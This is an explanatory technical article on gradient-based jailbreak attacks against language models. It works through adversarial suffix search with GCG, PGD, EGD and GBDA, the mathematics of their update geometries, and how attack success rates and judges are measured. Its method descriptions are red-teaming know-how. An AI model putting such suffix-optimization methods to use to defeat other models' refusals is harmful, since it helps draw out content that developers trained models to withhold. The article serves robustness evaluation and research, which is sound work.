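# How the choice of geometry in prompt optimization affects attack and defense results

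## What does a prompt optimizer search for, and where does geometry come in?

Prompt optimization is the automatic search for an input that makes a language model produce a chosen output. Developers use it to find better task instructions. Safety researchers also use it to attack models by searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out answers the developers trained the model to refuse. Many of these searches rely on gradients, which measure how fast the model's output probabilities change in response to a small change in the input. They therefore need a convention for measuring the size of a change, and this convention is the geometry of the search.

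### Tokens, suffixes and the target loss

The input of a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens, but a toy vocabulary of *red*, *green* and *blue* is enough to show the mathematics. Each token corresponds to a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else, so *red* is (1, 0, 0) and *green* is (0, 1, 0). A prompt of ten tokens is then a table of ten such rows.

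Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates a reply by choosing one token, appending it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole reply is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built the attack against which most later ones compare themselves, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Their method leaves the user's request as it stands and adds an adversarial suffix, a run of tokens that the attack may choose freely. To compare one suffix with another they needed a number to minimize, and they took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply with a fixed phrase:

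$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the full prompt, suffix included, and *y\** is the target reply. If the target has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. A better suffix might raise the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8 and lower the loss to about 0.33. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to open with the target.

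The target is only the opening of a response, a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. Zou and colleagues did not use a complete harmful answer as the target because that would prescribe one wording where many would do and would tie the suffix to a single request. They also did not target the first word alone, because a suffix can make an agreeable first word likely by telling the model to forget the request and do something else, which doesn't help the attacker. The method assumes that a response that begins by agreeing will go on to answer the request. This is usually reasonable, but the target loss is only a proxy for harm, since a model can produce the expected opening followed by nonsense, or a harmful answer without that opening.

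### From tokens to token distributions

Gradient methods work well on images because an attacker can brighten a pixel by 1% and see the effect. Text doesn't allow such small changes, since the vocabulary has nothing between *red* and *green*. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out that inserting the single token "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Trying every combination of tokens is also infeasible. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, put the number of candidates per position at about 65,000 for one of the models they attacked, so a suffix of only ten tokens has more than 10<sup>48</sup> possible values.

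The way round this goes through the model's first operation. Before it computes anything else, the model replaces each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a table. Guo and colleagues extend the lookup so that it accepts a mixture. Where a position would normally hold one token, they put a token distribution, a list of non-negative weights over the vocabulary that sum to one, and they feed the model the weighted average of the embeddings:

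$$e(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j \, e(j)$$

Suppose the toy tokens have the embeddings (2, 0) for *red*, (0, 2) for *green* and (0, 0) for *blue*. The distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) then gives the model the vector (1.0, 0.6), which is not the embedding of any token. The rest of the network can still process it because everything after the lookup is arithmetic on vectors. Shifting a little weight from *red* to *green* changes the vector and the loss slightly, and the loss is now differentiable with respect to the weights.

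A relaxed prompt has a distribution over tokens at each position under attack. The set of all distributions for one position is a simplex. With three tokens, the simplex is a triangle whose corners are the tokens. With a real vocabulary, it has tens of thousands of dimensions. At a corner, the weighted average of the embeddings is the embedding of one token, so every ordinary prompt is also a relaxed prompt. But a user can't type a relaxed prompt that mixes tokens at one position, such as half of *red* and a third of *green*.

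The search therefore has to go back to the corners. Rounding replaces each distribution with its most probable token, so (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes *red*. Geisler and colleagues round after every step, compute the loss of the resulting real prompt and return the best one found. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) does the same. Both check the rounded prompt because a low loss on the relaxed prompt does not guarantee a low loss on the rounded one. The difference between the two losses is called the rounding gap. Guo and colleagues, who draw tokens at random from their distributions instead of taking the most probable, give the same warning about their samples.

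Geometry affects how a prompt optimizer turns a gradient into a step. At a given relaxed prompt, the gradient gives, for each position and each token, how fast the loss would change if that token's weight grew. The optimizer uses these rates to pick a nearby point with a lower loss, and which points count as nearby depends on how distance is measured. For example, if *red*, *green* and *blue* have weights (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), moving 0.01 from *red* to *green* covers the same straight-line distance as moving it from *red* to *blue*. Under a proportional measure, the move to *blue* is much longer, because *blue* doubles while *green* grows by only about 2%. An optimizer that limits the length of its steps will therefore promote a rare token more readily under straight-line distance than under the proportional measure, even though the gradient is the same.

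The attacks of Geisler and colleagues and of Biswas and colleagues both use the relaxed prompt and a target loss of the kind just described, but they measure changes to the prompt differently. Geisler and colleagues' attack, PGD, uses the Euclidean update, which measures absolute differences, while Biswas and colleagues' attack, EGD, uses the entropic update, which measures proportional ones.

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients inside the model, which requires its weights. Papers in this literature usually call this white-box access, by which Geisler and colleagues mean knowledge of the parameters and architecture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and would class an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as "gray-box". Few outsiders have the weights of a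 commercial model, but NIST explains that white-box testing is meant to expose a system to worst-case adversaries and evaluate possible mitigations.

### How an attack becomes a percentage

Researchers usually summarize such a test with the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack obtains output that a judge counts as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate counts how many requests the attack succeeded on, not how many attempts worked, so it depends heavily on how many tries each request gets. In their example, a comparison by Huang and colleagues, one method scored 89% and GCG 31% on the same model, but the first method drew 392 replies per request and GCG drew one. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, then with the same model and an equally good attack, 392 independent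 replies have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful reply.

The judge matters at least as much. Early work used string matching. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of apologies and other refusal phrases, so even gibberish counts as a success. Later judges are classifiers trained on labelled replies, or language models given the reply and written criteria. Biswas and colleagues require both a "yes" verdict from a language model and a sufficiently high harm score from a second model.

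*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the judge. GCG, run against Llama 2-7B on 50 requests, had a success rate of 34% by string matching, 4% by a trained classifier and 18% by a language model with written criteria. Each request had one final reply, so the differences do not come from picking among candidates. For attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language, the average success rate over three models was 96.0% by string matching and 2.7% by the language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues add that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, which would take independent labels for the individual replies.

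*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several language-model judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks and found the judges, on average, only slightly better than chance. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals, and any judge gets those right. The finding is therefore strong evidence about doubtful cases but weaker evidence about a judge's accuracy over a whole test. Human labels also contain some noise. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) cites an agreement coefficient of 0.823 between annotators for one widely usable set, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

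An error rate that was the same everywhere would do limited damage to comparisons. The trouble comes when it varies. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate for one reply per request as

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The reported rates still come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards "harmful" on one system and towards "harmless" on the other. The same can happen between two attacks on a single model. If two geometries lead to different kinds of suffix, and these provoke different kinds of reply, part of any difference in their scores may belong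 to the judge.

### What a failed search leaves open

Suppose the judge is perfect and the attack still fails on nearly every request. The allowed set may contain no harmful prompts, which would be a property of the model, or it may contain some that this search missed, which would be a property of the model and the search together. The reported percentage is the same in both cases.

Geisler and colleagues define the allowed set as the permissible changes to a prompt, which for jailbreaks means any choice of suffix with the rest of the prompt held fixed. In image research, the set has a fairly natural limit, since a change should be too small to notice. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreaks have no such limit, because a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the input was. So even if no ten-token suffix jailbreaks a model, a long role-play might still do so.

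*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) formalizes the distinction for image classifiers. *L* is the true adversarial risk, the average loss when every input is replaced by the worst one in its neighborhood, and *L̂* is the loss that a particular attack causes. The paper calls the difference, *L* − *L̂*, the model's obscurity to that attack. It cannot be negative, since no attack can cause more loss than the worst input. A successful attack therefore proves that a bad input exists, but a failed one could mean either that there are few bad inputs or that obscurity is high. With language models, even a reported success is proof only if the judge is correct, because the judge can mistake a failed attack for a successful one.

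Other fields also distinguish whether a suitable input exists from how to find it. *GenCtrl* (2026), which treats dialogue with a model as a control problem, separates the question of which outputs are reachable from the design of an input that reaches them. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that for several standard network components, including those of GPT-style transformers, almost every setting of the parameters allows every output to be produced by some input. They stress that such an input may still be infeasible to find. Their theorem applies to continuous vectors, whereas a suffix of fixed length has only finitely many possible values, so it does not show that a harmful suffix exists or how hard one would be to find.

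Proofs that a model is robust are scarce. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no input in a given set succeeds as an attack, as comparatively underexplored for large generative models. In practice, most claims of robustness rest on searches that failed to find a successful attack. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) warned against treating such failures as proof of safety, because the attacks of the time were too weak to tell a robust model from a fragile one.

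An experimenter can change the geometry of the search, meaning how it measures distance, while keeping the model, the allowed set, the target loss and the judge fixed. This tests whether the measure of distance alone affects which prompts the search finds and the verdict on the model. If an attack fails after a defender alters a model, the defender needs to know whether the harmful prompts are gone or whether that kind of search no longer finds them. An evaluator who ranks models by their resistance to a single attack needs to know whether the ranking would hold under a different measure of distance.

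## What does it mean to choose a geometry for token distributions?

To change only the geometry of a search, we need an update rule that lets us replace the measure of distance and keep everything else fixed. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in 1983, is such a rule. It works like gradient descent, except that the user supplies the distance. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) sets out the two standard cases of mirror descent, the Euclidean and entropic updates.

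### Distances built from a convex function

Mirror descent derives its distance from a mirror map, a strictly convex and differentiable function Φ that assigns a number to each token distribution. The graph of such a function curves upward everywhere, so it lies above all of its tangent planes. The Bregman divergence from a distribution π to a distribution *q* is the height of the graph at *q* above the tangent plane at π:

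$$D_\Phi(q,\pi)=\Phi(q)-\Phi(\pi)-\nabla\Phi(\pi)^\top(q-\pi)$$

The divergence is zero when *q* equals π and positive otherwise. It usually changes when *q* and π are swapped, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

PGD uses the mirror map Φ(*q*) = ½ Σ *q*<sub>j</sub>², half the squared length of *q*. Its Bregman divergence is half the squared straight-line distance between *q* and π, ½ Σ (*q*<sub>j</sub> − π<sub>j</sub>)². EGD uses the negative entropy, Φ(*q*) = Σ *q*<sub>j</sub> ln *q*<sub>j</sub>. Its Bregman divergence between two token distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *q*<sub>j</sub> ln(*q*<sub>j</sub>/π<sub>j</sub>), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

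In the earlier example, we start at (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and move 0.01 of probability from *red* to either *green* or *blue*. The Euclidean divergence is 0.0001 in both cases, while the KL divergence is about 0.0002 for *green* and 0.0040 for *blue*.

The difference comes from the curvature of the two functions. The second derivative of the negative entropy with respect to a weight is one over that weight, so it is 2 at a weight of 0.5 and 100 at a weight of 0.01. The second derivative of half the squared length is 1 everywhere. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) describes the entropic geometry as penalizing changes to coordinates that are already small.

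### The step and the projection

Let π be the current token distribution at one position and *g* the gradient of the loss there, with one entry per token. Close to π the loss is nearly linear, and moving to *q* changes it by about *g*·(*q* − π). Minimizing this linear estimate alone would send the search straight to a corner, to whichever token has the smallest gradient entry, however bad the estimate is that far away. Mirror descent therefore adds a charge for distance:

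$$\pi^{+}=\arg\min_{q\in\Delta}\left\{\,g^\top q+\frac{1}{\eta}\,D_\Phi(q,\pi)\right\}$$

Here Δ is the simplex and η is the step size. A larger η weakens the penalty on distance, which allows a longer move. Choosing a geometry means choosing Φ, the only choice left once the loss and step size are given.

By the chain rule, a token's entry in *g* is the inner product of its embedding with the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed embedding. If that gradient is (1, 0.5), the toy embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) give entries of 2, 1 and 0 for *red*, *green* and *blue*. Because the weights of *q* sum to one, adding the same number to every entry of *g* changes the objective equally for every *q* and doesn't affect which *q* is chosen. We can therefore subtract 1 from each entry to get (1, 0, −1), which is easier to work with and leads to the same step.

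A second way of writing the step explains the name. *Convex Optimization* (2014), a monograph on optimization algorithms, maps π to its mirror image ∇Φ(π), takes an ordinary gradient step there and maps the result back to a point *y*:

$$\nabla\Phi(y)=\nabla\Phi(\pi)-\eta g,\qquad \pi^{+}=\arg\min_{q\in\Delta}D_\Phi(q,y)$$

The point *y* may lie off the simplex, with negative weights or weights that don't sum to one. The final operation, the Bregman projection, replaces *y* with the closest point on the simplex, as measured by the same divergence. The two forms agree because expanding *D*<sub>Φ</sub>(*q*, *y*) and dropping the terms without *q* leaves Φ(*q*) − ∇Φ(π)·*q* + η*g*·*q*, which is η times the earlier objective up to a constant.

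### Half the squared length gives PGD's update

At π, the gradient of half the squared length is π itself, so the mirror step is ordinary gradient descent, *y* = π − η*g*. The Bregman projection is then the point of the simplex closest to *y* in straight-line distance.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a short proof of how to find it. Every weight of the projected point has the form

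$$\pi^{+}_j=\max(y_j+\lambda,\,0)$$

with a single shift λ for all tokens, chosen so that the weights sum to one. The shift has to be common to all tokens that keep some weight. If two of them had shifted by different amounts, passing a little weight from one to the other would bring the result closer to *y*. A token that the shift would push below zero stops at zero.

To find λ, the algorithm sorts the entries of *y* from largest to smallest. For each *j*, it computes the shift that would make the *j* largest entries sum to one. It then uses the shift for the largest *j* whose *j*-th entry stays positive after shifting. Suppose *y* is (−0.3, 0.3, 1.0). These entries already sum to one, so keeping all three tokens requires no shift and leaves *red* negative. The two largest entries sum to 1.3, so keeping only those requires a shift of −0.15. The projected distribution is (0, 0.15, 0.85),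 which gives *red* a weight of exactly zero.

Geisler and colleagues regard these exact zeros as a strength of PGD, because a distribution concentrated on few tokens is closer to a real prompt. In one run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open model, the average number of tokens with nonzero weight per position fell from about 65,000 to about 10. PGD also applies a second projection that limits how spread out a distribution may be, so this drop can't be attributed to the simplex projection alone.

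### Negative entropy gives EGD's update

The gradient of the negative entropy has entries 1 + ln π<sub>j</sub>. The mirror step therefore reads ln *y*<sub>j</sub> = ln π<sub>j</sub> − η*g*<sub>j</sub>, or

$$y_j=\pi_j\,e^{-\eta g_j}$$

Each weight is multiplied by a positive factor, which exceeds one if the token's gradient entry is negative. No weight can become negative, but the sum is usually no longer one. The Bregman projection has to minimize Σ *q*<sub>j</sub> ln(*q*<sub>j</sub>/*y*<sub>j</sub>) over weights that sum to one. At the minimum the derivative, ln(*q*<sub>j</sub>/*y*<sub>j</sub>) + 1, must have the same value for every token. All the ratios *q*<sub>j</sub>/*y*<sub>j</sub> are then equal, and the projected point is simply *y* divided by its sum:

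$$\pi^{+}_j=\frac{\pi_j\,e^{-\eta g_j}}{\sum_k \pi_k\,e^{-\eta g_k}}$$

In a relaxed prompt, each position gets its own divisor. *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (Benamou, Carlier and colleagues, 2014) states the result for matrices with prescribed row sums, and Biswas and colleagues use it.

The exponential is never zero, so a positive weight stays positive after any finite step. *Optimal Transport with Adaptive Regularisation* (2023) illustrates on a three-token simplex how the level sets of half the squared length cut through the edges of the triangle, while those of the negative entropy do not.

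The entropic and Euclidean methods both project onto the simplex, though papers often present the entropic update as a way to avoid projection. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025, conference version) states that EGD removes the need for PGD's projection onto the simplex, then defines a Bregman projection onto the simplex as part of EGD. *Convergence Rate Bounds for the Mirror Descent Method* (2023) is more careful and says only that negative entropy avoids the "direct use of projection". The KL projection has a simple closed form, division by the sum, whereas the Euclidean projection uses a sort and a threshold.

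A faster projection also saves little computation. Geisler and colleagues measured 28.2 iterations per second for PGD and 29.3 for Guo and colleagues' attack, which has no simplex projection. Running the model takes nearly all the time in both, so if EGD outperforms PGD, a faster projection is unlikely to be the reason.

### One step by hand

Suppose the distribution over *red*, *green* and *blue* is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the gradient is (1, 0, −1) and the step size is 0.5. The Euclidean update subtracts 0.5 from *red* and adds 0.5 to *blue*, which gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). This is already on the simplex, so the projection does not change it. The entropic update multiplies the weights by about 0.607, 1 and 1.649, which gives (0.364, 0.300, 0.165). Dividing by their sum, 0.829, gives (0.439, 0.362, 0.199).

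After one step from the same point with the same gradient, the Euclidean search rounds to *blue* and the entropic search still rounds to *red*. Each result is optimal only under its own measure of distance. When the distance penalty is the KL divergence, the objective (lower is better) is 0.38 at the entropic result, 0.50 at the starting point and 1.29 at the Euclidean result, so the Euclidean step is worse than not moving.

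The difference might arise only because a step size of 0.5 makes a larger change in one geometry than in the other, in which case tuning the step size would remove it. The table shows the results for other step sizes.

| Step size | Euclidean update | Rounds to | Entropic update | Rounds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | *red* | (0.538, 0.328, 0.134) | *red* |
| 0.5 | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | *blue* | (0.439, 0.362, 0.199) | *red* |
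| 0.9 | (0, 0.15, 0.85) | *blue* | (0.309, 0.380, 0.311) | *green* |
| 1.2 | (0, 0, 1) | *blue* | (0.222, 0.369, 0.409) | *blue* |
| ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | (0, 0, 1) | *blue* | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | *blue* |

Under the Euclidean update, *red* and *blue* both have a weight of 0.35 at a step size of 0.25, while *green* still has 0.3, so *green* is not the most probable token at any step size. Under the entropic update, *green* overtakes *red* at η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when 0.6*e*<sup>−η</sup> drops below 0.3. *Blue* overtakes *green* at η = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when 0.1*e*<sup>η</sup> exceeds 0.3. For every step size in between, the entropic search rounds to *green*.

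Rescaling the step therefore can't make the two updates agree in general. The entropic update does reach (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) when its step size is ln 6, but apart from the start, that is the only point the two paths share.

*Green* gains weight under the entropic update even though its gradient entry is zero. For a small step, the update changes each weight by approximately

$$-\eta\,\pi_j\,(g_j-\bar g),\qquad \bar g=\sum_k \pi_k g_k$$

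so a token gains if its gradient entry is below the average under the current weights. Most of the weight sits on *red*, the worst token, which puts this average at 0.5. *Green*, at 0, is better than average and at first grows exactly as fast as *blue*, because its larger weight makes up for its smaller advantage. The Euclidean update compares *green* with the plain average of the three entries, which is 0, and leaves it where it is.

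The factor π<sub>j</sub> is the inverse of the negative entropy's second derivative. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that as the step size shrinks to zero, mirror descent with any suitable mirror map becomes natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. Raskutti and Mukherjee (2013) prove in *The information geometry of mirror descent* that the two methods are exactly equivalent for finite steps when the natural gradient is taken in the mirrored coordinates.

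The table also shows the path a search takes over several small steps, because with a fixed gradient, two steps of 0.5 end where one step of 1 does in both geometries. Both attacks test the rounded prompt after every step, so an entropic search with small steps would try *green* on its way from *red* to *blue*, while a Euclidean search would skip it. For *green* to become the top token at some point, its weight must exceed the arithmetic mean of the other two weights (0.35) under the Euclidean update, but only their geometric mean (about 0.245) under the entropic one. The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so with a fixed gradient, small entropic steps pass through every token that Euclidean steps do, and sometimes through more.

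This doesn't make the entropic update better. The Euclidean search reaches *blue* at a total step of 0.25 and the entropic search at 1.10, so the entropic search is slower if *blue* is the token that works. In a real attack, the gradient also changes after every step, so the two searches get different gradients once their distributions differ.

### What the convex theory promises

The usual argument for the entropic update on a simplex is a theorem about convex losses. *Convex Optimization* proves that after *T* steps of a suitable fixed size, the average of the points visited has a loss within

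$$R\,L\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}}$$

of the minimum. *R*² is the largest amount by which the mirror map exceeds its value at the starting point, and *L* bounds the size of the gradient in a norm that depends on the mirror map. A better geometry is one with a smaller product *RL*.

Suppose that no gradient entry exceeds *G* in absolute value and the search starts from equal weights on all *V* tokens. For half the squared length, *R*² is about ½, but the size of the gradient is its ordinary length, which can reach *G*√*V* when all entries are large. For negative entropy, *R*² is ln *V*, and the size of the gradient is its largest entry, at most *G*. The two guarantees are

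$$\text{Euclidean: } G\sqrt{\frac{V}{T}}\qquad\qquad \text{entropic: } G\sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{T}}$$

The simplex is a little larger when measured in the entropic geometry, but the gradient is much smaller. *Stochastic Mirror Descent under Iterate-Dependent Markov Noise* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for noisy gradients. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the Euclidean error bound is about 54 times the entropic one. Both bounds fall with the square root of the number of steps, so a Euclidean search needs nearly 3,000 times as many steps for the same guarantee. With *G* = 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 2,200 entropic steps or 6.5 million Euclidean ones. After 500 steps, the Euclidean bound is 11.4, which is uninformative because the losses of two token distributions can't differ by more than 2 when the gradient's entries are at most 1 in size.

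These are only upper bounds, and a weak guarantee doesn't imply poor performance. Levy and Duchi (2019), in *Necessary and Sufficient Geometries for Gradient Methods*, call the common practice of comparing upper bounds "prima facie illogical", but they also prove that a gap of this kind can be real. For every Euclidean method, some sequence of linear losses makes its regret (the total loss in excess of the best fixed choice) larger than that of a suitable mirror descent method by a factor of order √(*V*/ln *V*). Their proof concerns a somewhat larger set than the simplex, updates that do not project back onto it, and worst-case losses, whereas a prompt attack minimizes one fixed loss that wasn't designed to defeat the optimizer.

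The advantage also depends on the assumption about gradient entries. If the gradient's Euclidean length is at most *G* regardless of the number of tokens, the Euclidean bound becomes *G*/√*T*. The entropic bound doesn't change, so it is now worse, by a factor of about 4.7 for 65,000 tokens. If instead only *s* entries are nonzero, each of size at most *G*, the Euclidean bound is *G*√(*s*/*T*), which is lower than the entropic bound when *s* is below 2 ln *V*, or about 22 for the same vocabulary.

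Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2026), in *Block-Norm Geometries for Online Mirror Descent with Sparse Losses*, show that when losses are sparse, neither the Euclidean nor the entropic geometry is necessarily the best. They split the coordinates into random blocks, measure Euclidean distance within each block, and add up the results. One block gives the Euclidean geometry, and one block per coordinate gives, in effect, the entropic one. In a simulation on a simplex with 4,096 coordinates, an intermediate number of blocks gave the lowest regret. They also prove that hedging by naively alternating between two mirror maps can make regret grow in proportion to the number of steps, even when it would grow more slowly with either map alone.

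Prompt gradients are probably dense. Each entry is the inner product of a token's embedding with the same vector, and there is no reason for that product to be zero for most of the vocabulary. This favors the entropic update, though less so if a few entries are far larger than the rest, so the sizes of the entries should be measured.

A more serious obstacle is that the theorem requires a convex loss. Gerbelot and colleagues point out that, in learning problems, composing a convex loss with a predictor preserves convexity in general only if the predictor is linear in the quantities being optimized. A language model is far from linear in the weights of a relaxed prompt. The theorem also bounds the loss at the average of the points visited, and without convexity that average can have a high loss even if every point has a low one. For example, *red* and *blue* might both work at some position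 while an even mixture of them does not.

For the actual problem, Biswas and colleagues prove something much weaker. With small enough steps and a sufficiently smooth loss, the entropic update converges to a critical point, which may be a poor local minimum. A critical point here is one from which no small move within the simplex lowers the loss to first order. They describe it as a point of zero gradient, but the gradient need not be zero on a simplex. In the toy example it is (1, 0, −1) everywhere, and the update still converges to the *blue* corner. The theorem gives no convergence rate and doesn't compare the entropic update with the Euclidean one. The 54-fold ratio is therefore a reason to try the entropic geometry on a language model, but it can't be used to predict how much that will help.

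Biswas and colleagues add that their theorem does not cover the version of EGD they run, which passes the gradient through Adam, an optimizer that divides each entry by a running estimate of its typical size. PGD also uses Adam. Levy and Duchi describe adaptive methods of this family as choosing a new quadratic mirror map at every step, so Adam further changes the geometry of the published attacks from that of the two updates derived here.

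## Which geometry do other attacks use without naming it?

PGD and EGD change the token weights directly, so the measure of distance is visible in the update. Other attacks change unbounded scores, whole tokens or embeddings. The choice of what to change also fixes a distance between prompts, so attacks that look like unrelated algorithms can also differ in geometry.

### Gradient descent on logits

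Guo and colleagues avoid the simplex constraint altogether. Their attack, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), stores an unbounded number θ<sub>j</sub>, called a logit, for every token at every position. The softmax function converts the logits to weights:

$$\pi_j=\frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}}$$

These weights are positive and sum to one for any logits, so gradient descent can run on θ without a projection. GBDA also adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logits and divides the result by a temperature *T* before taking the softmax. At a low temperature, one token gets nearly all the weight in each noisy sample, so the model receives something close to a real prompt. Geisler and colleagues point out that even when a low temperature concentrates the samples, the distribution they are drawn from can stay spread over many tokens.

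Soft-GCG, an attack that Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) introduce in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, has the geometry of GBDA rather than GCG, despite its name. It uses the same logits and noise as GBDA, lowers the temperature during the run, and finally takes the token with the highest logit at each position. The resulting suffix can serve as an attack or as a starting point for GCG.

It is easy to confuse gradient descent on logits with EGD, since both involve exponentials. EGD multiplies π<sub>j</sub> by *e*<sup>−η*g*<sub>j</sub></sup>, which amounts to subtracting η*g*<sub>j</sub> from the logit, where *g* is the gradient with respect to the weights. GBDA subtracts the gradient with respect to the logits. By the chain rule this is *Jg*, where

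$$J=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$$

is the matrix of derivatives of the weights with respect to the logits. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, study the same two updates in programs that learn to play games, where probabilities of actions take the place of token weights. They turn the second update into the first with a one-line change that leaves the softmax out of the gradient computation.

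### Three flows on the simplex

As the step size shrinks to zero, each update becomes a continuous motion of the weights. The three motions, or flows, differ only in the matrix that multiplies the gradient:

$$\text{Euclidean: }\dot\pi=-Cg\qquad \text{entropic: }\dot\pi=-Jg\qquad \text{softmax logits: }\dot\pi=-J^2g$$

The centering matrix *C* = *I* − **11**<sup>⊤</sup>/*V* subtracts the average of all *V* entries from each entry. This average arises because the Euclidean projection shifts every entry by the same amount. At the edges of the simplex, the average excludes tokens that stay at zero.

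The entropic flow is the previous section's small-step formula, −π<sub>j</sub>(*g*<sub>j</sub> − ḡ), in matrix form. Evolutionary game theorists call it the replicator equation. In the third flow, the logits move at the rate −*Jg*, and a small change in the logits changes the weights by *J* times that amount, so the weights move at the rate −*J*²*g*. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also notes that gradient ascent on softmax logits resembles but does not match the replicator equation, and that the natural gradient recovers it.

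At the toy distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with gradient (1, 0, −1), the weights move at these rates:

| Flow | *red* | *green* | *blue* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Entropic | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Softmax logits | −0.108 | +0.081 | +0.027 |

Only the proportions within a row matter, because the step size can rescale a whole row. Gradient descent on logits raises *green* three times as fast as *blue*, although *blue* has the lower gradient entry. If the gradient stays fixed, all three searches end at *blue*. The Euclidean search skips *green* on the way, while the entropic search rounds to it for 37% of the time it takes to make *blue* the most probable token, and the logit search for 73%. (For the logit search, it is easiest to follow *e*<sup>−θ<sub>j</sub></sup> for each token, a change of variable from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures*.)

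The third flow is based on straight-line distance between logits, which are the logarithms of the weights plus a constant shared by all tokens. In the earlier example of moving 0.01 of probability away from *red* at (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), the KL divergence is about 20 times as large for the move to *blue* as for the move to *green*. Half the squared distance between logits is about 400 times as large for *blue* as for *green*. Logit methods therefore favor already probable tokens even more than EGD does. Hennes and colleagues observe that the difference in speed between the two flows grows near the corners, where the logit search can almost stall.

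For a given draw of Gumbel noise, the noisy weights move according to −*J*²*g*/*T*², where *J* is evaluated at those weights. Halving the temperature quadruples 1/*T*², but it also pushes the noisy weights toward a corner, where *J* vanishes. Lowering the temperature during a Soft-GCG run therefore changes the effective step size as well as making the prompt less mixed.

### Token swaps and signed gradients as steepest descent

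Steepest descent is another way to build an update from a distance. Gunasekar and colleagues define its step as the vector *v* that minimizes

$$g^\top v+\tfrac12\|v\|^2$$

where the norm ‖*v*‖ can be any measure of a vector's length. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.5). Under the Euclidean norm, the step is (−1, −0.5), which is ordinary gradient descent. The ℓ<sub>1</sub> norm adds up the absolute changes, so it pays to spend everything on the coordinate with the largest gradient, and the step is (−1, 0). The ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm counts only the largest absolute change. Moving the second coordinate as far as the first then costs nothing extra, and the step is (−1.5, −1.5). *Non-Euclidean Broximal Point Method* (2025) derives the two non-Euclidean cases in general: ℓ<sub>1</sub> gives greedy coordinate descent, which changes one coordinate at a time, and ℓ<sub>∞</sub> gives signed gradient descent,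 which uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

GCG starts from a real prompt, which is a corner of the simplex at every position. Replacing *red* with *blue* moves a weight of 1 from *red* to *blue*, an ℓ<sub>1</sub> change of 2, and every other single-token swap has the same length. For each unit of weight moved, the linear estimate of the loss changes by the new token's gradient entry minus the old token's. Among all changes of length at most 2, the one that lowers this estimate most therefore moves a full unit of weight between the best pair of tokens, which is one swap at one position. Zou and colleagues say that greedy coordinate descent motivated their method.

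At each position, GCG shortlists the tokens with the lowest gradient entries. It then draws a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and adopts the prompt with the lowest true loss.

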